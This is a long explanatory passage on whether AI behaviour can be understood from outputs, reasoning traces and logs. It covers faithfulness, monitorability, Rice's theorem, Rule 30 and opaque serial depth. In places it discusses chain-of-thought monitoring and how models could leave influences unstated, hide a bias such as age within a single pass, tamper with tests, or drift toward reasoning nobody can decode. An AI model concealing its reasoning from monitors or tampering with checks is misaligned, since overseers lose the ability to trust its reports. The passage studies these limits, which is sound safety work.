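# Whether AI systems can be understood from their outputs and logs, and what limits explanation before a result appears

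## What a language model computes, what it writes and what is recorded

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It can answer a question, complete a half-written program or, when an operator connects it to other software, write commands that the software carries out. People who rely on these systems often want to know why a model gave a particular answer or took an action. The obvious place to look is the text, which includes the answer, the pages of reasoning that often precede it, and whatever record the operator kept. The model produces its text through a very large amount of arithmetic, which operators mostly do not keep and researchers can read only in part. People disagree about how well the text can substitute for the arithmetic as an explanation, and about whether anyone can know why a result is coming before it arrives.

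### From prompt to answer

Before a prompt reaches the model, a small program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits and punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. For example, Gemma 3, a family of models that Google lets anyone download, has a vocabulary of about 262,000 entries, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). Its tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, so "1945" becomes four tokens.

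The model then converts each token into a list of numbers, called a vector. *Gemma explained* (Ji, 2025) prints the full architecture of the largest version, Gemma 3 27B, in which each vector has 5,376 numbers and passes through 62 layers. Each layer changes the vector in two steps. First, an attention step mixes in information from the vectors at earlier positions in the text, but not later ones, because the later text does not exist yet when the model is writing. Then a small network processes each position separately. How these steps change the vector depends on the model's weights, about 27 billion values that are set during training and stay the same from one prompt to the next.

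One run through all the layers is a forward pass. The numbers that the network computes on the way are its activations. At the end of the pass the model turns the vector at the last position into a score for every entry in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

In this formula, z_i is the score of token i, and T is the "temperature", a setting that the operator chooses. A low temperature puts nearly all the probability on the top-scoring token, and a high one spreads it more evenly. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. After the words "The capital of Australia is", a forward pass might give "Canberra" 94 percent and "Sydney" 3 percent (the figures are invented). The software adds the drawn token to the end of the text and runs the next pass on the longer text, so an answer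 of 500 tokens takes about 500 passes.

Much of the information in the final vector is lost when the software picks a word. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) says that if the vector represented a real ambiguity between two next steps, that ambiguity disappears once the word is picked. This is a little too strong as a description of the whole system, because the model also keeps a cache. At each layer the attention step computes two shorter vectors for every position, and later passes can use them, so partial results do survive from one token to the next. However, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) traces the possible routes and finds that nothing computed in a late layer can get back to an earlier layer except through a token that the model has written.

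Some current models work differently. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a small "drafter" that proposes several tokens ahead for the main model to accept or reject, so one pass of the main model can settle more than one token. This mostly affects speed. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, may differ more. Press reports describe it as a "looped transformer", a network that sends its vectors through the same layers repeatedly before it produces a token. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) notes that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. If the reports are right, the model can do far more computation for a single token than its number of layers would suggest.

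### Written reasoning

A model can write other text before it gives an answer. In the early 2020s, researchers noticed that models did better on hard problems when a prompt told them to work through the problem in writing first. This text is called written reasoning, or a chain of thought. The model produces it one token at a time, like all its output, and every later pass takes it as input. In a long multiplication, for example, the model can write out the partial products and then have them as input when it adds them up. Korbak and colleagues describe text used this way as working memory.

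Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train language models to write reasoning before they answer, and these are called reasoning models. During training, the model attempts a problem many times, a scoring program rewards good answers, and the weights are adjusted to make the attempts that produced them more likely. A current example is Gemma 4's "thinking mode", which puts a reasoning trace before the response.

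In the plain version of this training, the score depends only on the final answer, not on the reasoning. Korbak and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a reasoning model's text may contain things that training would have punished in an answer, such as a plan to cheat. When an ordinary model reasons on request, its reasoning has been under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as its answers. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) draws a less comfortable conclusion from the same fact. It describes written reasoning as an intermediate product, like the activations, which the model learns to make because it helps produce a well-scored output. Because people can read this reasoning, it can look like a complete account of the computation, but training for good answers does not specifically reward completeness. The two views are compatible, and both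 are probably right.

### The computation, the stated reasons and the log

Suppose a company gives a model a failing software test to fix, and twenty minutes later the test passes. Someone who wants to know why can consult three different things.

There is the computation, thousands of forward passes with their activations. It is what actually produced the fix.

A model's stated reasons come in several versions that are easy to confuse. The raw reasoning is the text the model writes before its final answer. Many products show the user a shortened summary instead, which is why Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, restricted their work to models whose raw text they could get. If the user later asks the model why it changed a certain line, the reply is new text from new forward passes, and it may have little to do with the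 passes that changed the line.

The log is the stored record of a run. It contains the prompt, the outputs, the tool calls (commands to other software) and their results, and sometimes the written reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, distinguishes three sets of information a reviewer might get from such a record: the reasoning alone, the actions alone (tool calls, their results and the final answer), or everything together. Logs can have gaps, and even a complete log can show which commands ran but not why the model issued them. It can also accurately record a stated reason that was not the real one, since models sometimes leave out things that influenced their answers.

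### How much smaller the text is

It is easy to work out how far apart the text and the computation are in size. Picking one item from a list of N takes log₂ N bits, a bit being one yes-or-no choice. For a vocabulary of 262,144 entries that comes to exactly 18 bits. (The vocabulary table in Ji's printout has 262,208 rows, which changes the result only in the fourth decimal place.) One layer's activation vector at one position holds 5,376 numbers, and at the 16-bit precision in which Google DeepMind releases the unquantized model, that makes:

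5,376 × 16 = 86,016 bits

So one vector takes nearly 4,800 times as many bits as the output token. The outputs of all 62 layers total about 5.3 million bits per token. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) compares a token of about 15 bits with a smaller vector of 2,560 numbers, which takes 40,960 bits, or roughly 2,700 times as many.

Figures like these do not measure how much of a model's thinking stays hidden, although people sometimes quote them as if they did.

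The figures of 86,016 bits for a vector and 18 bits for a token are both upper limits. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) states that n tokens can carry n·log₂|V| bits, where |V| is the size of the vocabulary, and that m vectors can carry m·d_eff·log₂ B, where d_eff is the number of coordinates that effectively carry information and B is the number of distinguishable values in each. A vector would reach 86,016 bits only if all 5,376 coordinates varied independently and each of the 65,536 settings of a 16-bit number made a difference, and there is no reason to expect that of a trained network. The 18-bit figure is also too high. If "Canberra" had a probability of 94 percent, its appearance conveyed less than a tenth of a bit.

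Another is that the weights and the text so far between them fix every activation, apart from small rounding differences between machines. Anyone who holds both can run the passes again and get the numbers back. For a model with public weights, then, the missing 86,000 bits are recoverable, and the difficulty lies in reading them. (For most commercial models only the developer has the weights, so an outsider faces both problems.)

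Most of the numbers a model computes may also be irrelevant to what people want to know. If a model that sorts job applications rejects a candidate because of her age, one short sentence would explain that far better than a dump of the activations. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* that written reasoning cannot and should not reflect every detail, because describing each influence in full would amount to copying out the forward pass. They think good reasoning text is an abstraction that names the key factors and steps behind the answer, though they concede that which factors count as "key" is underspecified. This still seems the right standard. A few hundred words can hold an adequate explanation, but comparing the size of the text with the size of the computation cannot show whether the text names the right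 factors and steps.

### Faithful, plausible, legible, monitorable

Four terms for the quality of an explanation are common in this field, and treating one quality as a sign of another causes much confusion.

An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately represents the process that produced the answer. This definition follows *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which distinguishes faithful explanations from *plausible* ones, meaning those that convince people. Suppose the model that sorts applications rejects a woman because of her age. The explanation "rejected because of her age" is faithful, while "too little management experience" is plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a separate text generator that learns from explanations written by people and then produces similar ones for another model's decisions. Its explanations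 will sound right, but nothing connects them to how the other model reached its decisions. They worry most about a judge who mistakes such an explanation for the model's actual grounds for predicting that a defendant will reoffend.

An explanation can also be accurate but unpersuasive. Under the scoring rules of Emmons and colleagues, a model that answers a multiple-choice question and writes that it guessed at random gets full marks for setting out its reasoning, because there was no reasoning to leave out.

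Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness comes in degrees, because any explanation is an approximation and so loses something. They doubt that a strictly faithful explanation will ever be found. They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, since a reader who already understood the process would not need one. A reader's approval measures plausibility instead. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, suspect that the practice of reading a model's reasoning has spread so widely, despite its known faults, because the text is accessible and usually sounds plausible.

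Text is *legible* if a person can follow its words and steps. Emmons and colleagues count reasoning as legible even when it is confused, follows wrong paths or has no bearing on the final answer, provided that a reader can follow it. They give a separate score for *coverage*, which is whether the text contains all the steps a person would need to reach the same output. A proof in a language the user cannot read would score badly on legibility but could still have perfect coverage. Clear text that leaves out the deciding step would be legible but have poor coverage.

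Guan and colleagues define *monitorability* as a monitor's ability to predict a specified property of an agent's actions accurately. They stress that it depends on the monitor as much as on the text it reads. In their example, a monitor that cannot process French is given a faithful output in French. Monitorability also depends on the property being predicted. A monitor might easily tell from a model's reasoning that the model tampered with a test, but find no sign in the same reasoning that the user's opinion had swayed it.

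Monitorability does not require faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg invented an example, for a different purpose, that shows why. In it, a system highlights the words it supposedly relied on for its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Every highlight misrepresents how the system reached its answer, but a user who noticed the pattern could tell every right answer from every wrong one.

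### Predicting and explaining

That user could predict something without being able to explain it, which is common. Sailors relied on tide tables for centuries before Newton explained the tides. Seismologists, by contrast, can usually work out which fault slipped after an earthquake, but they still cannot predict the date of the next one.

People can sometimes predict what a language model will do without knowing how it does it. Someone who has watched a model solve a thousand algebra problems can be fairly confident that it will solve the next one. Other results can be explained only afterward. If an agent deletes the wrong folder, the log may show that a configuration file it opened halfway through the job contained an outdated path. The path explains the deletion quite well, but nobody could have given that explanation at the start because nobody knew what was in the file.

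Explaining a result beforehand requires more than either of these, because a person has to state what will cause the result before there is a result to fit the story to. The random draw limits such explanations even in principle. A person who understood every weight in the network could explain why "Sydney" had a 3 percent chance, but could not have predicted that this run would print it without also knowing the outcome of the draw.

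Explaining a result "beforehand" can mean explaining it before the run begins, when only the prompt and a record of past behaviour are available, or partway through, when the model has written some of its reasoning but has not yet answered. At that second point, a reader may be able to predict the answer and give reasons for it. That may be early enough to stop a harmful command before it runs, but it is too late to help someone decide whether to deploy the model.

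Bürger and colleagues, following Guan and colleagues, separate three things an observer may want explained: what outcome the model produced, what steps it took to get there, and why, in the sense of what influenced it. A log of actions often shows the outcome. Influence is much harder to establish because it depends on what would have happened if the prompt had been different, and a single run contains no record of that.

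The evidence needs to show how much a person can correctly explain about why a result occurred from a model's outputs, written reasoning and log, and how early they can do so, whether during the run or before it.

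## Arguments from theory: can behaviour be explained before it happens?

People have argued since at least 1950 about whether anyone can predict what a machine will do, and mathematicians have proved several theorems that seem relevant. Most of this work is older than language models and assumes nothing about how they operate, so it is very general, but it tends to prove less about any particular model than it first appears to.

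### Wiener's argument from speed

The mathematician Norbert Wiener argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that people might be able to understand a machine, but not until it is too late.

Wiener concedes that people may be able to comprehend, "sooner or later", the behaviour of any machine they can build. But nothing guarantees that they will comprehend it faster than the machine runs, or even within a given number of generations. He adds that machines already act far faster than people over a limited range of tasks, so people may understand how a machine did a task only long after it has finished, when criticism can no longer prevent any damage. He concludes that understanding should develop in step with the machine's performance, and that when people cannot interfere once a machine has started, they should be sure that the purpose they gave it is the one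 they really want.

For all of this to be true, a machine only has to be faster than a person, not more intelligent. If an agent writes 100 tokens a second, it produces 360,000 tokens in an hour, or about 270,000 words. Someone who reads 250 words a minute would need 18 hours to read them.

Wiener also thought that an off switch was not enough. He compares the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he gets no information about where his limbs are. He also describes a bottle factory running at maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped it. This example is slightly odd, since the owner could have foreseen the glut with a pencil and paper. He understood the factory well enough but lacked a stock report. A log is a good remedy for a lack of information, but it does much less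 for an operator who has the record and has not yet worked out what it means.

Wiener compares the length of a run with the time people need to understand it, but people do not have to start again with every run. Someone who works out how a checkers program values its pieces can use that knowledge in every later game. Speed is only a problem for the part of an explanation that is new each time. Wiener partly answered this by noting that some machines learn. A checkers program that adjusted its own weightings between games might stop falling for a trick that used to beat it, leaving its opponent's knowledge out of date. A language model keeps the same weights from one prompt to the next, so knowledge about it lasts at least until the developer replaces it, which may be a matter of months.

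### What goes in and what comes out

Wiener rejected the popular view that machines can produce only what people have put into them and must therefore stay under human control. As a counterexample, he reports that a checkers program could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, using tactics that nobody had foreseen.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the best-known of these programs, disagreed in a reply published in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints part of it. Samuel insisted that, apart from occasional malfunctions, nothing comes out of a machine that was not put in. In his view, any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

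Samuel and Wiener disagreed partly because Samuel was writing about where a program's behaviour comes from, while Wiener was writing about whether anyone can foresee it. Samuel's program followed his instructions at every step and still played better than he did.

Ten years earlier, Turing (1950) had discussed a similar objection, which he credited to Ada Lovelace, that a machine can only do what people tell it to do. He thought that a learning machine's teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", but might still predict its behaviour to some extent. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the programmer tries to keep a clear mental picture of the machine's state at each moment. Turing did not say how much the teacher could predict, and he had no way to measure it. Researchers have since made some successful forecasts of this kind.

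### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

A stricter limit goes back to Turing's work of 1936. The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Suppose a checker always got this right. A programmer could then write a program D that takes the code of any program P, runs the checker on P with that code as P's input, and does the opposite of the checker's answer. If the answer is "stops", D runs forever, and if the answer is "runs forever", D stops. When D is given its own code, it does the opposite of the checker's answer about D. That answer is therefore wrong, so no checker can be right about every program and input.

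In 1953 the logician Henry Rice extended the proof that the halting problem is unsolvable to almost every question about what programs do. He proved that if some programs have a property of input-output behaviour and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. One such property is printing the word DELETE on some input. For any program P and input x, a programmer can write a new program that runs P on x, hides whatever P prints, and then prints DELETE. The new program prints DELETE if and only if P stops on x. A procedure that always answered the DELETE question correctly would therefore solve the halting problem.

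Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure for working out what every program does. Someone may still be able to work out what a particular program does, and for many programs this is easy. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that nobody can predict what an AI system will do.

A language model also falls outside the theorem for a more basic reason. Its prompts have a maximum length, so the number of possible prompts is finite. Each forward pass takes a limited number of operations, and the operator caps the length of the output, so every run ends. In principle, someone could settle any question about the model's behaviour by calculating the probability of every possible output for every possible prompt.

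The cost of doing so is absurd. With a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, which is 2¹⁸, the number of different ten-token prompts is:

(2¹⁸)¹⁰ = 2¹⁸⁰ ≈ 1.5 × 10⁵⁴

A computer that tested a billion billion prompts a second would need about 5 × 10²⁸ years to try every possible short prompt, and real prompts often run to thousands of tokens. The problem is decidable in principle, but exhaustive testing would take far too long to help someone who has to approve a model by a deadline.

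Putting a time limit on the halting problem has a similar effect. Anyone can find out whether a program stops within k steps by running it for k steps. However, a version of the argument about D proves that no general method can always do much better than that. (The same goes for an agent that writes and runs programs of its own, if the operator imposes a time limit.)

Often the question is about a single prompt, and the simplest method is to run the model on it. An operator can do this beforehand with a copy of the model that can't access anything it could damage. This trial run gives a prediction, which is good if the random draws and the environment are the same in the real run, but it does not explain the result.

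### Computational irreducibility

Predicting a system's behaviour by running it in advance takes as much work as the run being predicted. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019), the physicist Stephen Wolfram suspects that for many systems there is no way to significantly reduce this work. He calls such systems computationally irreducible. His favourite examples are cellular automata. In the simplest ones, each cell in a row is black (1) or white (0), and a fixed rule sets its next colour from its present colour and those of its two neighbours.

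Rule 90 is an automaton that does have a shortcut. A cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black, which amounts to adding the neighbours modulo 2 (keeping only whether the sum is odd or even). A single black cell gives this pattern:

```
step 0         1
step 1       1 0 1
step 2     1 0 0 0 1
step 3   1 0 1 0 1 0 1
```

If every second cell is left out, the rows become 1, then 1 1, then 1 0 1, then 1 1 1 1. These are the rows of Pascal's triangle with 1 for each odd number and 0 for each even one. The match is exact because each number in Pascal's triangle is the sum of the two above it, and Rule 90 does the same addition modulo 2. The cell at step t and position x, counting from the centre, is therefore:

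cell(t, x) = C(t, (t + x)/2) mod 2

Here C(n, k) is the binomial coefficient, the number of ways to choose k things from n. The formula applies when t + x is even and x is no more than t cells from the centre. All other cells are white. Édouard Lucas proved in the 19th century that C(n, k) is odd exactly when every binary digit that is 1 in k is also 1 in n, so we can tell whether the coefficient is odd without calculating it.

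For the cell 40 places to the right of the centre at step 1,000, k is (1,000 + 40)/2 = 520. In binary, 1,000 is 1111101000 and 520 is 1000001000. Both 1s in 520 line up with 1s in 1,000, so the cell is black. Two places further right, k is 521, or 1000001001, and its last 1 lines up with a 0, so that cell is white. Finding each cell's colour this way takes ten digit comparisons, whereas drawing the pattern down to step 1,000 takes about a million cell updates.

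Rule 30 is almost as simple to state. Condrey (2026), in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, writes it as

new cell = left XOR (centre OR right)

where XOR means "exactly one of the two" and OR means "at least one". The OR is what causes the trouble. As Wolfram points out, in ordinary arithmetic modulo 2 it adds a single product term, and without that term the rule would be Rule 150, which also has a fast digit test. With it, the column below the starting cell looks random. Wolfram has run batteries of statistical tests on this column and found no significant deviation from randomness. He also tried to get a neural network to compute it and got nowhere.

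The obvious way to find the nth cell of the column is to run the rule for n steps, which takes on the order of n² updates. In 2019 Wolfram offered $30,000 in prizes for answers to three questions about the column, including whether finding the nth cell always takes at least on the order of n computational steps. All three were still open in October 2026, according to an amateur project page, Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*. A month earlier, Condrey had proved that no column ever settles permanently on one colour, whatever finite set of black cells the rule starts from. That proof does not exclude longer repeating patterns or a faster way to find the nth cell.

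Rule 30 has no known shortcut, and Wolfram only suspects that none exists. Shortcuts can turn up late. Wolfram recalls that until the 1990s people assumed that computing a digit of π required computing all the earlier ones, and that Simon Plouffe found a way around this in 1995, although computing the nth digit still takes at least on the order of n work. Parts of the Rule 30 pattern already have shortcuts. Nersissian (2026), in *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135*, gives a formula for the eighth diagonal from one edge that needs only three of Lucas's digit tests. He also warns that the existence of a short formula puts no limit on the work of finding it.

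Rule 30 is the reverse of the sailors' tide tables, because its mechanism is known but nobody knows how to predict a given cell's colour without doing a large part of the run. The whole rule fits on one line and the log records every cell, so anyone can explain afterwards why a cell is black by tracing it back through the cells above it. Samuel and Wiener would both be right about this automaton, because everything in the pattern comes from the rule and the starting cell, yet people cannot foresee it. The explanation afterwards is also of little use, because for a cell a thousand rows down it goes through hundreds of thousands of other cells. There may be no shorter explanation based on a few key factors.

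Nobody has proved that any language model is irreducible in this sense, and there is decent evidence that much of what models write is reducible. Gemma 4's drafter, for example, saves time only because a smaller computation can often predict the output of a larger one. The harder parts of a long calculation may not be reducible, because one forward pass can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence. A model may therefore have to write out the intermediate steps, and a person who wants the exact result may have to wait for it to finish.

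However, people rarely need to predict every token, and even Rule 30 is predictable on average. By Wolfram's count, 500,025,038 of the first billion cells in the column are black. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) proves that from a random starting row, a cell has exactly a one-half chance of being black at every later step, though the proof does not cover a starting row with a single black cell. Someone could use these facts to forecast the share of black cells very accurately without predicting the next cell any better than chance. A similar forecast for a language model might be enough to set an insurance premium, but an operator could not use it to predict whether the next command will delete a folder.

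Forecasts from past behaviour also depend on that behaviour continuing. Wolfram found a four-colour automaton whose centre column looks random for about 250 steps, then settles on one colour and keeps it for at least a million more. The first 200 rows show no obvious sign of the change.

### How hard it is to explain a network

Complexity theorists have also studied explanation itself, asking how the work grows with the size of the network.

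*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) considers networks that take yes/no inputs and give a yes/no answer. Suppose such a network sorts job applications, each with 60 yes/no entries, and rejects one. The applicant might want to know whether changing one or two entries would have got her accepted. She might also want a *sufficient reason*, a set of her entries that guarantees rejection whatever the other entries are.

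For a network with a single layer, both questions are easy. Each entry adds a fixed amount to a score, so only the entries with the largest effects need to be examined. In a network with several layers, the effect of one entry can depend on all the others. Barceló and colleagues proved that the question about changing a few entries is then NP-complete, which means that a proposed answer is quick to check, but no known method always finds one quickly. Checking whether a given set of entries is a sufficient reason is coNP-complete, so a counterexample would be quick to check but may be very hard to find. Deciding whether a sufficient reason of a given size exists is the hardest of these tasks, because it combines a search over sets with a hard check on each one.

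Even on this small form, if someone proposes five entries as the reason, the other 55 can take 2⁵⁵ combinations, or about 36 million billion. Trying them all at a billion a second would take more than a year, and there are about 5.5 million possible sets of five entries.

Researchers who study the inside of a network often look for a *circuit*, a part of the network that produces a given behaviour by itself. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analysed many versions of this search, including for simple layered networks. Many were intractable, including versions that ask for the smallest circuit that reproduces the behaviour. Several stay intractable even when the network or the circuit is small in some respect, or when an approximate answer is enough. Some more modest goals are tractable. For example, there is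 a fast method for finding a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one unit it needs to do so. Such a circuit may be far larger than necessary, but it is still a real part of the mechanism.

### Typical cases, samples and machine readers

All these hardness results concern the worst case. They show that every known fast method fails on some networks, but the networks people train may be much easier to analyse. Engineers who check chip designs routinely solve NP-complete problems with huge numbers of variables, because real designs have structure that their software can exploit. Trained networks probably have exploitable structure too, but how much is an empirical question.

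A guarantee is also more than most people need. Someone who suspects that five entries caused the rejection can hold them fixed, fill in the other 55 at random from real applications, and run the network on 10,000 such forms. If it rejects them all, the person can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 0.03 percent of such forms are exceptions. The test takes seconds instead of a year. It could still miss a rare exception, and it depends on sampling the right forms, but an employment tribunal would surely accept weaker evidence.

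Someone still has to think of the right five entries, and a fast machine can help. People don't need to trust the machine or know how it arrived at its suggestion, as long as they can check the suggestion easily. If the suggestion is that changing two particular entries will flip the decision, a single run of the network will show whether it is right. This is the best reply to Wiener, who assumed that understanding has to proceed at human speed.

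Using a second machine to explain a model's behaviour works only where the explanation is easy to check. If the explanation is that the model altered a file because it had misread the user's aim, it is not clear what test would confirm this. Without a test, the operator is relying on a second fast machine that he does not understand either, which is the same problem Wiener described.

Even a perfect check may not bring understanding. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero. The proof is 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs, and it has passed several independent checks, as Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports. Alpöge also tried to produce a version for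 people to read. It came to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Within a week Brumfiel (2026), in *The math community reacts to an AI-generated solution*, was asking whether anyone would ever understand the proof. Here every step is on record and a computer has confirmed all of them, but mathematicians still cannot say why the theorem is true. (How Claude found the proof is a separate question, which the Lean code does not address.)

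Wiener's conclusion is better supported than the broader ones people draw from the theorems, mainly because he claimed less. Nobody has proved that a particular model's answer can't be explained in advance. But it seems right that no method will work for every system, that an exact prediction can sometimes take about as much computation as running the system, and that nothing guarantees an explanation in time to act on it. People can only find out by testing whether an explanation will come in time for a given model and question.

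## Theory and measurement: how much reasoning can go unwritten

If a problem is long enough that a model must write down some of its intermediate results, a person can read them before the answer appears. How useful this is depends on how much reasoning a model can do in a single forward pass, which researchers have recently begun to measure.

### The necessity argument

Korbak and colleagues distinguish between tasks where a model must write out its reasoning to succeed and tasks where it tends to do so but could succeed without it. The need to write is the better safeguard, because the tendency may disappear when developers change the training, for example by penalising long reasoning.

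The argument that models sometimes need to write out their reasoning is based on their fixed number of layers. Information only moves up through the layers during a forward pass, so the pass can complete only a limited number of steps that each depend on the one before. Some tasks need more. In an ordinary transformer, only tokens carry results back to the first layer, so on those tasks the model must put intermediate results into its text. Because the model learned from human writing, its tokens should also mean roughly what they mean to people.

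The claim about meaning is based on observation and has not been proved. Korbak and colleagues admit that a model could use its tokens to mean something completely different that nobody can decode. They expect the habits learned in pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict human text) to prevent this. But they warn that much more reinforcement learning could erode those habits, because it rewards text that leads to right answers whether or not anyone can understand the text.

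Even if every step holds, the argument shows only that some of the reasoning is in the text. A model that sorts job applications might write out a long calculation of each candidate's experience and still take age into account within a single forward pass, without writing that down. Korbak and colleagues think that many of the most serious harms require difficult reasoning, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, but they leave open whether all of them do. An agent can also do harm with little reasoning, for example by deleting the wrong folder with one short command.

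### What a shallow circuit cannot do

The claim that some tasks need a longer chain than one pass can supply comes from the theory of circuits. A circuit is a network of simple gates that each combine a couple of inputs into one output. Its *depth* is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output.

Suppose each gate can add two numbers, and the task is to add eight. In the first round, four gates add the numbers in pairs. Two gates add those results in the second round, and one gate adds the last two sums in the third. The circuit has seven gates but a depth of only three. Doubling the list adds one round, so ten rounds are enough for 1,024 numbers.

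Other tasks seem to require their steps to be done in order. One example is squaring a number, keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed large number, and repeating this with the remainder a million times. Each squaring needs the previous remainder. For a well-chosen divisor, nobody knows how to reach the final remainder without doing the squarings more or less in order, so a thousand computers would finish hardly sooner than one.

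Theorists have proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers is equivalent to a shallow circuit. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) summarise these results in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. Depending on the assumptions, the circuit's depth either stays constant as the input gets longer or grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. If conjectures that most complexity theorists accept are true, some problems that an ordinary computer solves in reasonable time cannot be solved by any circuit that shallow. One such problem is planning a series of actions whose outcomes are partly random.

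Writing out the reasoning removes this restriction, because each new pass can build on the text from earlier ones. Korbak and colleagues cite a proof that a transformer with written reasoning is strictly more powerful than one without it.

These theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so they don't predict the input size at which a particular model will fail. A shallow circuit can also escape these limits, and compute any function, if it is large enough to store the answer to every possible input. Children do something similar when they memorize that 7 × 8 is 56 instead of adding up sevens. A large model can store many results, so a task that takes a person twenty steps may take the model far fewer.

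### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, wanted a number for particular models. The obvious number is the count of layers, but people don't agree on what a layer is. So they break the network down into elementary gates. A gate may combine two numbers by adding them, multiplying them or taking the larger, or it may apply a simple function to one number. They define the depth of a network that computes the function f as

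Depth(f) = min over circuits C [ max over paths P in C of length(P) ]

The maximum is the length of the longest path through a circuit, and the minimum is the smallest such length among all circuits that compute f. The definition allows only circuits whose size grows at most polynomially with the number of weights, to exclude giant tables of answers.

The next step is to mark some points in the computation as readable, which for an ordinary transformer means the prompt and every token it writes. The *opaque serial depth* is the greatest depth of computation between readable points:

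Opaque serial depth = max over readable points u of Depth(f_u)

Here f_u is the function that produces u from the other readable points that feed into it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a toy network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. As its last step, each hidden unit replaces negative numbers with zero.

- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight (1 step) and applies the function (1 step), which makes 2.
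- In the second, each unit multiplies its four inputs by weights, all at the same time (1 step), adds the four products in pairs (2 steps), and applies the function (1 step), which makes 4.
- The output multiplies four inputs by weights (1 step) and adds the products (2 steps), which makes 3.

The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

For a real network it is probably intractable to find the shallowest possible circuit. But any circuit that computes the right function gives an upper bound, and the network itself supplies one. By this method Brown-Cohen and colleagues get 4,490 for Gemma 3 1B and 11,662 for Gemma 3 27B, at the longest text each can handle. The larger model has about 27 times as many weights but only 2.6 times the depth. The length of the text hardly matters either. For the 27B model the bound is

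11,322 + 20 · log₂ T

where T is the number of tokens. Going from 1,024 tokens to the maximum of 131,072 adds 140 steps, or about 1 percent.

When the 27B model writes a 500-token answer, the longest chain through all its passes could run to about 5.8 million operations, which the readable tokens divide into 500 pieces of 11,662 operations each. Nobody knows how to convert these operations into steps of reasoning. One addition inside a matrix multiplication isn't a thought in any useful sense, and 11,662 operations might amount to three inferences or to thirty. The operation count is therefore more useful for comparing designs than for judging a single model.

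### Designs that carry results back without words

The measure is most informative when comparing designs. In a transformer, each attention step can draw on all earlier positions at once, but it also moves the computation up a layer. An unreadable path therefore has at most as many attention steps as the model has layers.

A recurrent network instead keeps a running summary and updates it at every position. The summary at position 500 depends on the one at position 499, and so on back to the start. A chain of unreadable computation can therefore run through the whole text.

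Continuous latent reasoning goes further by feeding the final vector of one pass straight into the first layer of the next, without choosing a token. Meta's experimental system COCONUT works this way. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple rule for such systems, multiplying the depth of one pass by the number of latent steps.

The table shows how the depths grow for L layers, T tokens and vectors of D numbers. The last two columns leave out all constants and assume 60 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and, for latent reasoning, a latent step at every position.

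| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth | 16,384 tokens | 32,768 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | L (log T + log D) | 1,560 | 1,620 |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) log D | 197,328 | 393,936 |
| Continuous latent reasoning | T · L (log T + log D) | 26 million | 53 million |

Doubling the length of the text barely changes the figure for the transformer, but it doubles the figure for the recurrent network and slightly more than doubles it for latent reasoning.

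The figure for recurrent models is a worst case, because if the rule for updating the summary is simple enough, a circuit can combine many updates at once, much as it adds a long list in a few rounds. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, uses recurrent layers called Gated DeltaNets. Sheffield and colleagues find that it has significantly more depth per layer than standard transformers, and they regard the change as somewhat concerning. Yet by their count, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, which is far below what the table would allow.

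Looped transformers fall in between. Their depth is the depth of one loop multiplied by the number of loops, so a 60-layer network that runs twice is about as deep as an ordinary 120-layer network. A developer can keep the number of loops small, but adding loops is much easier than building a network with more layers.

### What counts as readable

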